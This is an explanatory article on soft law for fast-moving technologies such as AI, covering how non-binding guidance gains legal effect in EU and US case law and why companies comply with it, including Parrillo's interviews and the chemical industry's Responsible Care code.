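# Soft Law and Guidance Documents for Fast-Moving Technologies: Do Companies Comply?

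## What is soft law, and why is it used for fast-moving technologies?

Soft law is any public expectation of conduct that is not itself legally binding and that no court can directly enforce. It includes regulators' guidance, technical standards, codes of practice and companies' public promises. Hard law is a legally binding rule that a court or authority can enforce.

Binding law and soft law often cover the same conduct. European Union law requires a website to obtain a visitor's consent before it sets advertising cookies, and a regulator can fine a company that doesn't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but this definition doesn't specify what a valid consent banner looks like. For that, companies look to texts such as the 2020 guidelines on consent from the European Data Protection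 Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In the Board's view, scrolling down a page alone does not count as consent. The guidelines are not binding on companies, so a regulator that wants to fine a company over its banner has to show a breach of the law itself. However, the company can learn from the guidelines how regulators read that law.

### A scale from soft to hard

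Scholars have never quite agreed on what soft law is, as Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, noted. A common way round the dispute is to treat hardness as a matter of degree. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three dimensions for measuring it. (Duncan Snidal was one of the colleagues, and he and Kenneth Abbott applied the scale in a companion article, so it often goes by their two names.)

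- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor and so opens the actor's behaviour to legal scrutiny.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct that it requires, authorises or forbids.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules.

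Each dimension can vary independently. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise, and courts have strong authority to interpret it. Abbott and colleagues rank that combination as almost equal to full legalisation. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but its drafters used general language and set up no independent authority to apply it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

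Abbott and colleagues would call the ozone convention partly soft. This section's definitions are stricter and depend only on obligation, so a vague treaty is still hard law, though a weak example of it. Precision and delegation then describe how much specific guidance a text gives a company and who has the power to check compliance.

The scale leaves out compliance because, if a rule counted as hard only when people obeyed it, nobody could ask whether harder rules produce more obedience. It also leaves out content, so a declaration and a treaty with identical wording can sit at opposite ends.

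Five kinds of soft law recur in data protection, finance, internet governance and AI. Abbott and colleagues classified only one of these, technical standards. The others are classified here using Abbott and colleagues' three tests.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory opinion: an authority's non-binding reading of a binding law | None of its own | Medium to high | High, through the law behind it |
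| Supervisory guidance: the same from a financial supervisor, which also inspects the firms it addresses | None of its own | Medium to high | High, with regular inspection |
| Technical standard: a specification from a standards body | Low | High | Low |
| Code of practice: a written set of measures that companies may sign | Low | Varies | Low, unless a law gives an authority a role |
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no law required the company to make | Low | Usually low | Low |

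The first two rows, regulators' opinions and supervisory guidance, show an unusual combination of strong delegation and low obligation. Abbott and colleagues observed that in international affairs, strong delegation of a judicial kind almost never accompanies low obligation. Both rows are guidance documents, meaning texts in which an authority explains how it reads or will apply a binding law. The combination is possible here because the authority's powers come from that law rather than from the guidance.

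### Interpreting a law or standing alone

The most important distinction within soft law is between guidance that interprets a binding law and guidance that stands alone. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on options for the Council of Europe, makes the same distinction between recommendations that complement a binding instrument and those issued without one.

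*Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) describes two American texts on AI that carried different risks for companies that disregarded them. In April 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, told companies that it intended to use two credit statutes and its general power over unfair or deceptive practices to keep AI systems fair and truthful. A company that disregarded this statement risked a case under existing statutes. The FTC has since brought cases over algorithmic products, and in some it required the company to destroy the algorithm. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with five principles, including notice to the people affected and a human alternative to automated decisions. Critics called it toothless, and a company that disregarded it risked only criticism if it broke no law.

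Some arrangements fall between soft law and binding law. A legally backed code, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, is optional to sign but offers a recognised way to meet a binding duty. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must either follow a voluntary guideline or state publicly why it does not. Interpretive guidance can also acquire legal weight if courts start to rely on it.

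### The pacing problem

The usual reason for choosing soft law in technology is that technology changes faster than legislation, which is known as the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a fellow there, have based much of the argument for AI soft law on this problem. In the Carnegie Council interview *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez explained that a new technology needs money and ideas, while a statute needs legislators to agree, the executive to sign and outside interests to go along, so the statute will be slower almost by definition.

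A law starts to become outdated as soon as it passes. Marchant argues that machine learning makes this worse because some systems keep learning after a regulator has approved them, so a single review before sale misses later changes. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, explored a pre-certification programme that would have handled complex software more flexibly. It abandoned the programme in 2022 after concluding that it did not fit the agency's existing statute.

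Marchant's other example is nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council interview, he recalled a meeting of US federal agencies about 15 years earlier at which every agency expected to rely mainly on soft law, alongside existing regulation, for the next decade. They did not yet have the definitions or measurement methods that a regulation needs. He wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the United States still had no binding rules specific to nanotechnology.

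The strong claim, that binding law is impossible for fast-moving technologies, has held up less well for AI. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) expected no comprehensive regulation "for some time" unless a disaster forced it, and in 2023 he thought a binding treaty was unlikely any time soon. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and that September the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature, as Pasqua recounts in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*. Five years after Marchant's 2019 paper is slow relative to the technology, but it shows that binding law was possible.

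### The case for soft law

The first advantage of soft law is speed. Any organisation can adopt a soft law text without a rulemaking procedure, and governments can do so without a parliament. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump asked AI companies to submit unreleased frontier models (the most capable ones) for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and ruled out any licensing requirement. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls the order a textbook example of soft law. By contrast, a Senate bill that would make pre-deployment risk reviews mandatory for AI in areas such as employment and housing was first introduced in 2024 and had not reached a floor vote by September 2026.

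Soft law is also easier to revise, at least in principle, though the evidence is mixed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024, which is no faster than a busy legislature would be. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded, issues new guidance much more often, according to Pasqua.

Soft law can also draw on more technical expertise. Public agencies often lack the staff to write technical rules, while a standards body can call on the engineers who build the systems. Marchant reported in 2019 that the engineering society IEEE had more than 250 experts working on its guide to ethical AI design. The guide's second draft addressed over 120 issues, and IEEE had approved work on fourteen related standards. Soft law is also free of the limits that a legislature puts on each agency's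 mandate, so it can cover a technology used in hospitals, banks and cars.

Reach across borders may be the most solid of the four advantages. Unlike most statutes, a standard isn't limited to one jurisdiction. Non-binding text can also define terms that binding law adopts years later. The OECD principles had 47 adherents by May 2024, and the EU took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

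Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town", at least at first.

### The case against it

The main criticism of soft law, which Marchant himself makes, is weak accountability. Nobody can enforce soft law directly, so only the careful companies comply, which is roughly the reverse of what a regulator would want. A company can also adopt principles to look as if it is dealing with a problem, which critics of AI principles call ethics-washing.

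Vagueness makes the problem worse because no one can measure compliance with a promise to be responsible. Marchant thinks some vagueness is unavoidable when a technology has so many uses and such an uncertain future. Binding rules can also be vague. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU. Three-quarters of the binding instruments it found did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the fewest consequences.

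Capture is the risk that the companies under a rule come to shape it in their own favour. Soft law is open to it because its drafters usually want the companies in the room. Liu counts this participation as a strength, since firms are less likely to fight rules that they helped to write, but she also notes that outsiders may see little of how voluntary standards come about or whether anyone implements them. One trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, promised ethical design in its AI principles and in the same document promoted voluntary, industry-led standards. That does not prove capture. It does show an industry helping to write the expectations by which others will judge it. (Research on soft law has sponsors too: the Charles Koch Foundation, a philanthropy with free-market leanings, funded the Arizona State University project behind a special issue introduced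 by Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021).)

The last objection is that soft law replaces legislation. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, list three possible relations between the two: alternatives, complements and antagonists. Liu compares an American case in which they were complements with one in which an attempt to make them complements failed.

In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a cybersecurity framework. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 another order gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and agencies that did badly risked trouble with their technology budgets. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programmes matched a recognised standard such as the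 NIST framework. The framework remains voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights similarly began in 2012 as a voluntary blueprint that the Obama administration openly intended to turn into law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry thought it excessive, consumer groups thought it full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. Liu's explanation is that the government controlled its own agencies' budgets but had no similar control over companies across the economy. This is plausible, but two cases are too few to confirm it. They also don't show that the voluntary text caused the failure to legislate, since Congress might have passed nothing anyway.

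The large number of AI standards creates extra work for companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards and describes overlapping, competing schemes that leave companies with several sets of audits to pass.

### What 634 programmes contained

Gutierrez and Marchant's group at Arizona State University carried out what was then the largest survey of AI soft law. It was a scoping review, a broad search to map what exists in a field. According to Gutierrez and Marchant's *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a programme had to fit their definition of soft law (substantive expectations that government cannot directly enforce), emphasise the governance or management of AI, and be published by 31 December 2019. The work took about a year and a half, according to the ASU College of Law. The review found 634 programmes from 64 countries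 and regions, and the researchers coded each on up to 107 variables and themes. They searched mainly in English and used Google Translate for programmes in other languages, so the database probably understates activity outside English-speaking countries.

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90% of the AI soft law programmes identified dated from 2017 to 2019, and only 20 programmes from 2001 to 2014. The public sector acting alone created 36% of the programmes, a larger role for governments than the phrase "self-regulation" would suggest. *Soft law 2.0*, an article by the same group for the OECD's AI website, puts the share led by private companies alone at 23% in the United States and about 1% in Europe.

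Most programmes were general. Of the total, 54% were recommendations or strategies, and 25% were statements of principle. Standards, which are more precise, made up 9%.

Only about 30% of the 634 programmes (roughly 190) publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. This figure overstates how many had outside enforcement, because the researchers counted staff training, internal procedures, a dedicated budget and the appointment of an internal champion as mechanisms, along with third-party verification. On the other hand, some programmes may have had arrangements that they did not publish. The database also cannot show actual compliance, which is what inspection or measurement finds a company doing, as distinct from declared compliance, which is what the company says it does. Gutierrez and Marchant concluded from the count that soft law programmes should include incentives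 and mechanisms from the start.

They also predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. Measured by number of provisions, the forecast still holds for general-purpose AI in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped up to July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the count excludes most voluntary commitments by industry. Including them would lower the share further. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

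## What legal force does a non-binding document have?

No authority can punish a company merely for breaching a non-binding document, but the document can still determine whether the company wins or loses a case under a binding law. A court may rely on the document, general legal principles may bind its author to it, a statute may reward companies that follow it, or a company may have misled people by promising to follow it.

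### How a text gains legal effect

Courts can use guidance to interpret a binding law, and in the EU they have to consider it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established this in 1989 in the case of Salvatore Grimaldi, who wanted the Belgian authorities to recognise a hand condition as an occupational disease. The court held that two European Commission recommendations on such diseases gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to take them into consideration. Judges can still reject a recommendation after considering it. But if a judge in a dispute over a cookie banner adopts the European Data Protection Board's reading of "consent", that reading binds the parties as part of the judgment.

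American judges have more freedom. Under *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 Supreme Court case, they give an agency's interpretation only as much weight as its reasoning and consistency justify. That standard has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

Guidance can also bind the authority that issued it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), companies that the Commission had fined over a heating-pipe cartel challenged its use of its own guidelines on fines. The Court of Justice held that such guidelines are not rules of law, but that once the Commission has announced it will apply them, it cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company can therefore hold the Commission to guidelines that the Commission cannot enforce against the company.

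A safe harbour is a provision in binding law that protects a company if it follows a specified text. Ohio's defence against data breach lawsuits is one example. EU product law provides another. A product that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way, which often costs more. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it and its use is voluntary. The GDPR offers weaker protection. A regulator deciding on a fine must consider whether the company followed an approved code of conduct, but it may still fine a company that did.

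Finally, a company's own promise can become enforceable because breaking it misleads consumers. In the US, the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices, even if no statute required the company to make it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order restricting its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The order made a civil penalty possible, because the FTC generally cannot obtain one for a first deception of this kind.

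The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly mentions codes of conduct. A company that tells consumers it is bound by a code and then breaks it may be misleading them, if the commitment was firm and verifiable and the breach was likely to affect their decisions. Aspirational commitments do not count, which gives a company's lawyers a good reason to prefer them. For example, a promise to "put safety first" is almost impossible to enforce, while a promise to publish a test report before every release might be enforceable.

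The directive also covers how companies describe their services. In 2015 Facebook's registration page stated that the service "is and remains free". A German consumer association sued, and the German courts dismissed its claim because users paid no money. In November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina sided with the association, advising that handing over personal data for commercial use can count as payment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026). An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule, and her opinion does not bind them.

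### FBF v ACPR

The leading EU case on the legal status of guidance concerned the design of bank products. In March 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, issued guidelines on how banks should develop products for consumers. Under the guidelines, a bank should identify a product's target market, test the product, monitor it after launch and correct any problems. The EBA's founding regulation requires supervisors and banks to "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines. Each national supervisor has two months to confirm that it complies or intends to comply, or to explain why not.

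In September 2017 the French supervisor, the ACPR, published a notice that it complied with the EBA's guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the notice, arguing that the EBA had no power to regulate product design. The Conseil d'État agreed that the notice harmed the federation enough to give it standing to sue. In December 2019 it referred three questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021).

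1. **Can anyone ask the EU courts to annul the guidelines directly?** No. Article 263 of the EU's main treaty allows an action for annulment only against acts that are meant to have binding legal effects. The guidelines used "should", presented the EBA's view, and left supervisors free to depart from them if they gave reasons. The legislature had given the EBA a power "to exhort and to persuade", separate from any power to bind.

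2. **Can a national court ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines are valid?** Yes. Article 267 lets national courts refer questions about the validity of EU acts, and it covers all acts of EU institutions, binding or not. EU law also did not require the federation to show that the guidelines concerned it directly and individually.

3. **Did the EBA exceed its powers?** No. The judges applied strict review, because an agency free to issue any guidelines it liked could upset the division of powers between EU institutions. But they found the guidelines valid. EU directives require banks to have sound internal governance and risk management, and a bank that sells unsuitable products may face liability and penalties. Guidelines on product design therefore helped supervisors to apply those directives consistently.

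In his opinion in *FBF v ACPR*, three months before the judgment, Advocate General Michal Bobek (2021) had reached the opposite conclusion on the third question. He saw a "clear mismatch" between the guidelines and the directives they were based on. The directives mostly concerned corporate governance (how a company organises and controls itself), while the guidelines concerned which products it should sell and to whom. He compared this to car manufacturing, where a rule about who is responsible for fixing faults differs from a rule about which customers a new model should suit. The Commission largely agreed with him, but thought a directive on mortgage credit could support part of the guidelines.

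The judges had a point that badly designed products can cost a bank a lot of money, but so can almost anything else a bank does. On that reasoning, it is hard to see where the EBA's power to issue guidelines ends. Filippo Annunziata, a law professor writing for Oxford's law faculty, thinks the Court relied on the EBA's general aims to go beyond the wording of the directives.

Bobek also doubted that the guidelines were non-binding in practice. He argued that once a supervisor opts in, banks have little or no choice. The ACPR could not penalise a bank simply for ignoring the guidelines, but it could treat this as bad practice and issue a warning. A bank that disregarded the warning would risk disciplinary proceedings. Bobek would have judged the guidelines by whether people could reasonably see them as inducing compliance, but he accepted that under the Court's existing test they would probably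 count as non-binding.

The case ended in December 2021, after four years of litigation, when the Conseil d'État (2021) rejected the federation's challenge and ordered it to pay the ACPR €3,000 in costs. The court found that the ACPR had only encouraged banks to change their practices and had created no new obligations. It also described the guidelines as addressed directly to banks, whereas the Court of Justice had described supervisors as the only addressees.

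### Meta and WhatsApp against the data protection board

Two later cases, both brought by companies in the Meta group, show how much it matters whether a text is binding. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on "consent or pay", a model in which users either accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay a fee. The data protection authorities of Norway, the Netherlands and Hamburg had requested the opinion. The Board concluded that large platforms offering only those two choices will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent, and suggested that they consider a free version with less intrusive advertising.

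Meta asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the opinion and award damages. *Meta Platforms Ireland v EDPB* (2024), the court's notice of the action, lists seven grounds, including that the Board had invented an obligation not found in the GDPR. In an order of April 2025, the court dismissed the case because the opinion had no binding legal effects, so it never decided whether that claim was true (*Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd contre Comité européen de la protection des données*, 2025).

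The court reasoned that the opinion was a framework for analysis, in which the Board repeatedly told regulators to judge each case individually. The Board had issued it under a GDPR provision for questions of general application, and the GDPR does not oblige regulators to follow such opinions. The Board itself had argued that regulators must take "utmost account" of them, but the court found that this duty applies only to opinions on a regulator's specific draft decisions.

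Meta's best evidence was a statement from the Irish regulator, which leads on cases against the company, that it felt obliged to take the opinion into account. The court replied that regulators' duty to cooperate with each other cannot make a non-binding text binding, even if they have to consider it. The Board could later impose the same view on the Irish regulator through a binding decision, but it might also change its mind when it examined Meta's actual service. The damages claim failed partly because Meta's predicted loss of revenue also depended on decisions that nobody had yet taken.

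Meta appealed on 10 July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order deeming challenge to EDPB* (2025). MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reports Meta's complaint that the General Court's reasoning was contradictory and insufficient. The appeal, C-454/25 P, still appears to be undecided.

WhatsApp's case concerned a binding decision. The Irish regulator had investigated how clearly WhatsApp explained its use of personal data, but other national regulators objected to its draft findings. The Board's decision settled the dispute in 2021, finding additional infringements and requiring Ireland to reconsider the fines, which came to €225 million in total. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge in 2022, reasoning that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could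 contest the final Irish decision in a national court.

In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that the Board had stated its final position and left the Irish regulator no discretion over the result. The Board's decision therefore changed WhatsApp's legal position directly. WhatsApp has won only the right to have its challenge heard, and the General Court must now decide whether the Board was correct.

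Healy and Hunt (2026), two lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, suggest in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* that the same reasoning could open non-binding opinions to challenge. This seems doubtful for opinions like the one on consent or pay, since WhatsApp won because the decision it challenged was binding and left no discretion. It is more plausible for opinions on specific draft decisions, because a regulator that refuses to follow such an opinion can trigger a binding decision.

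### Rules and guidance in the United States

In American law, the question is instead whether the agency used the right procedure for the kind of text it issued. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to create new binding duties must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. The result is a legislative rule, which has the force of law. Two kinds of text don't need this process: interpretive rules, which explain what existing law means, and policy statements, which announce how an agency plans to use its discretion.

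The exemption lets agencies change course quickly. In 2006 the US Department of Labor advised that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed that advice without inviting public comments. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). However, guidance issued this way does not have the force of law.

The line between the categories is hard to draw. Under one test, from a 1993 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, a text is a legislative rule if the agency could not enforce the duty without it. For policy statements, judges look at whether the agency has left itself free to decide differently. In 1987 the same court considered the Food and Drug Administration's limits for a mould toxin in corn. The agency called the limits non-binding but had told producers to seek exemptions if they exceeded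 them. The court held that the agency had bound itself and should have invited comments. An agency's commitment to its own guidance can therefore make the guidance unlawful in the US, whereas in the EU companies can rely on such a commitment.

A disclaimer does not settle the matter either. In 2000 the Washington court set aside guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency on monitoring industrial emissions, although the document described itself as non-binding. Its judges looked at how officials used the text in practice, which is close to what Bobek wanted EU judges to do. But American companies face an obstacle of their own, because they can generally challenge only final agency action with legal consequences, and much guidance does not meet that test. (Congress can also review some guidance under a separate statute, which became an issue for US bank regulators' guidance on leveraged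 lending.)

### Does guidance escape review?

Critics object that guidance can work like law without the same safeguards. *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, from the newsletter EUTechReg, calls the European Data Protection Board's guidance "quasi-legislation" that national regulators often treat as mandatory. A company that disagrees with the guidance cannot challenge it directly and may have to risk an investigation and a fine before a judge considers its argument.

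The General Court answered that an opinion can affect Meta only through a later decision by a regulator or a court, which Meta can then contest. A national court hearing that case can ask the Court of Justice whether the opinion is valid. In March 2021 the Court of Justice declared an EBA recommendation invalid after such a request. There is also a practical reason to limit direct challenges. If companies could sue over every guideline as soon as it was published, regulators might publish fewer of them, and companies would learn how a regulator reads the law only once it investigated them.

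This answer is convincing on the law but less so in practice. A company needs a national measure that it can challenge, and countries differ on whether their courts will review one that is itself non-binding. It also needs a judge who is willing to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* reports that the French Banking Federation later brought a second case against EBA guidelines, and the Conseil d'État did not refer it. As a partial remedy, Bobek proposed that national courts should be able to annul the national measure that adopts the guidance without first asking the Court of Justice (summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court should declare the European Banking Authority Guidelines on Product Oversight*, 2021).

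Direct access could still be slow. WhatsApp challenged a binding decision from 2021, and it took until 2026 to establish that the EU courts had to hear its case. The objection is strongest in banking, where a supervisor can put pressure on a firm in many ways without issuing a decision the firm could take to court. It is weaker in data protection, where a fine still requires a breach of the GDPR itself.

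## Why do companies follow non-binding guidance, and how is compliance measured?

Companies mostly follow non-binding guidance because ignoring it would leave them worse off. They may be fined under the law behind the guidance, wait longer for a permit, face a less trusting examiner or lose a customer. Compliance is harder to measure than to explain, because companies may claim to comply when they don't, and those that do comply might have behaved the same way without the guidance.

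### Where the pressure comes from

Advocate General Bobek suspected that banks have little real choice about following guidance. Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), investigated a similar suspicion in the United States. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation. About a quarter worked for agencies and nearly half for industry, and most of the others came from NGOs and unions. He concluded that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that the pressure varies a lot between fields and officials usually don't intend it. Parrillo found his interviewees by asking each one for further names, so his study is good evidence of how the pressure works but can't be used to estimate what share of companies comply.

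The most obvious motive is fear that a regulator will enforce the underlying law. Parrillo breaks this fear into four parts: the chance that the agency detects the conduct, the cost of a case whatever its outcome, the chance of losing, and the penalty. Any of these can be small. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has so few inspectors that it can visit each employer only about once every seventy years on average. Interviewees thought companies other than large firms were less likely to follow OSHA's guidance. They had a similar view of the FTC's guidance on consumer protection.

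Companies face much more pressure to follow guidance when they need permission before they can sell a product. A lawyer who represents pesticide makers told Parrillo that the pesticide office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has even less enforcement capacity than OSHA, relative to its task. Yet manufacturers coordinate closely with the office because they cannot sell a new product until the EPA registers it. Most registrations are then permanent. According to an EPA official, a manufacturer that would do anything the office wanted before registration can politely decline afterwards. The company and the office are the same in both periods, so the change is fairly clear evidence of how much the need for approval matters.

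The risk of delay alone can be enough to make companies follow non-binding guidance. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and losing a year or two to a competitor would hurt them badly, so they do what the certifying office says. A pulp mill has to renew its air permit every five years, but its old permit stays valid while the EPA considers the application, so the mill can keep operating while it argues with the agency.

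Banks follow guidance largely because of their continuing relationship with supervisors. Examiners from one agency or another commonly visit a bank about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. Banking rules are so complicated that no bank complies with all of them all the time, and banks therefore want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones. A former senior Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that a bank should never defend itself by saying a text was "only guidance". In one case an examiner criticised a bank on the basis of an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank decided not to contest the criticism.

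A company can ask for an exception, but officials often refuse because competitors will complain of favouritism or ask for the same exception, and because each request takes staff time to evaluate.

The threat of legislation, which political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, can also push an industry to regulate itself. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat made companies willing to take part, but weakened once the industries had headed off a law. They attribute the difference in the two industries' later performance to market incentives. On this evidence, the threat of legislation is more effective at getting companies to make commitments than at getting them to comply.

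Even a credible threat to legislate can fail. Meyer describes a case in European intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of means, such as ship and rail. The industry took the European Commission's threat very seriously, but it did not have the expected effect. One difficulty with such threats is that companies share the benefit of avoiding a law. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others.

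Companies can share a reputation too. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a code of practice that every member had to adopt. The code seems to have protected reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accidents caused to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after Responsible Care was in place.

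Customers and business partners can demand compliance where no regulator does. Responsible Care's codes called on members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, so a firm outside the programme could face its requirements when negotiating with a member. Companies also have a reason to follow technical standards even if nobody checks. The main benefit is often that their devices work with others built to the same specification.

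Many companies also follow guidance because they want to know what the law requires. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance can be twenty to two hundred times as long as its regulations. A former senior official of the Food and Drug Administration told him that drug companies should be grateful for guidance, since they would rather find out before spending $100 million on a study that the agency will reject it. Critics of guidance tend to overlook this motive, which involves hardly any pressure.

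### A simple decision rule

One inequality can combine these motives. A company complies if

C < p × S + R + B

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability of a sanction for not complying, S is the size of that sanction (including legal costs), R is the reputational loss that the company avoids by complying, and B is any other benefit, such as a faster permit or a new customer. Strictly, p is the extra probability that comes from ignoring the guidance, because a regulator may also sanction a company that followed it.

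A warning letter can reverse a company's decision not to follow guidance. Suppose a company's cookie banner falls short of its regulator's guidance. Fixing the banner would cost €400,000, mostly in lost advertising revenue. A sanction would cost €5 million, but the company sees only a 2% chance of one, so the expected cost of a sanction is €100,000 and leaving the banner alone is cheaper. Then the regulator writes to the company about its banner, and the company raises its estimate to 10%. The expected cost rises to €500,000, which makes fixing the banner the cheaper choice.

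| Invented figures | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a sanction (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Size of the sanction (S) | €5,000,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Expected sanction (p × S) | €100,000 | €500,000 |
| Reputational loss avoided (R) | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Other benefit (B) | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Total gain from complying | €250,000 | €650,000 |
| Cost of complying (C) | €400,000 | €400,000 |
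| Decision | Ignore the guidance | Comply |

The letter raises p without changing the law or the fine, because the company now knows that the regulator has looked at its site. The company switches to complying when p passes 5%, since (€400,000 − €150,000) ÷ €5,000,000 = 0.05. If p had stayed at 2%, the regulator would have needed a sanction of more than €12.5 million to get the same result. Letters cost less, and the UK's privacy regulator used them in its campaign on cookie banners. But they depend on companies believing that enforcement will follow, so p will fall again if a regulator sends many letters and never acts on them.

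One of Parrillo's interviewees, who had worked in consumer finance, gave rough figures for the same calculation at a bank. If guidance threatened a business line worth $10 million or $20 million, keeping the line would not be worth antagonising the regulator, but it might be for a line worth $100 million. Although this is one person's estimate, it suggests that banks start to resist even supervisory guidance when enough money is at stake.

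The threat of legislation belongs in B, but a company should count only its own share of the benefit, and only to the extent that its conduct affects whether the law passes. For a small company, that is almost nothing. But King and Lenox expected a giant such as DuPont to take part in Responsible Care, because the industry's reputation depends so heavily on DuPont's own. Their data fit this expectation, since larger and better-known chemical firms were more likely to belong, as were those that concentrated on chemicals.

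People within a company may disagree about whether to follow guidance, and Parrillo describes the regulated firm as a "they", not an "it". Large firms now employ compliance officers whose careers depend partly on good relations with regulators. These officers may argue for following guidance that the sales department would ignore, so the company's decision can depend on who takes part in it.

A more serious problem is that the rule assumes a company must incur C to get R. If customers and journalists cannot see what happens inside the company, it can claim to comply, change very little and still get the better reputation.

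### What counts as compliance?

Studies of soft law need to distinguish whether companies say they comply, whether they actually do, and whether there is any effect on the harm the guidance was meant to reduce.

A website that says it asks for consent before setting advertising cookies is declaring compliance. If a scan shows that the site sets no such cookies until the visitor agrees, the site actually complies on that point. But visitors may click "accept" just to get rid of the banner, in which case advertisers track them as much as before.

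Responsible Care shows how widely reported compliance, actual compliance and results can differ. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. The programme's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. The company would have complied, but the people living near its plants would have been no better off.

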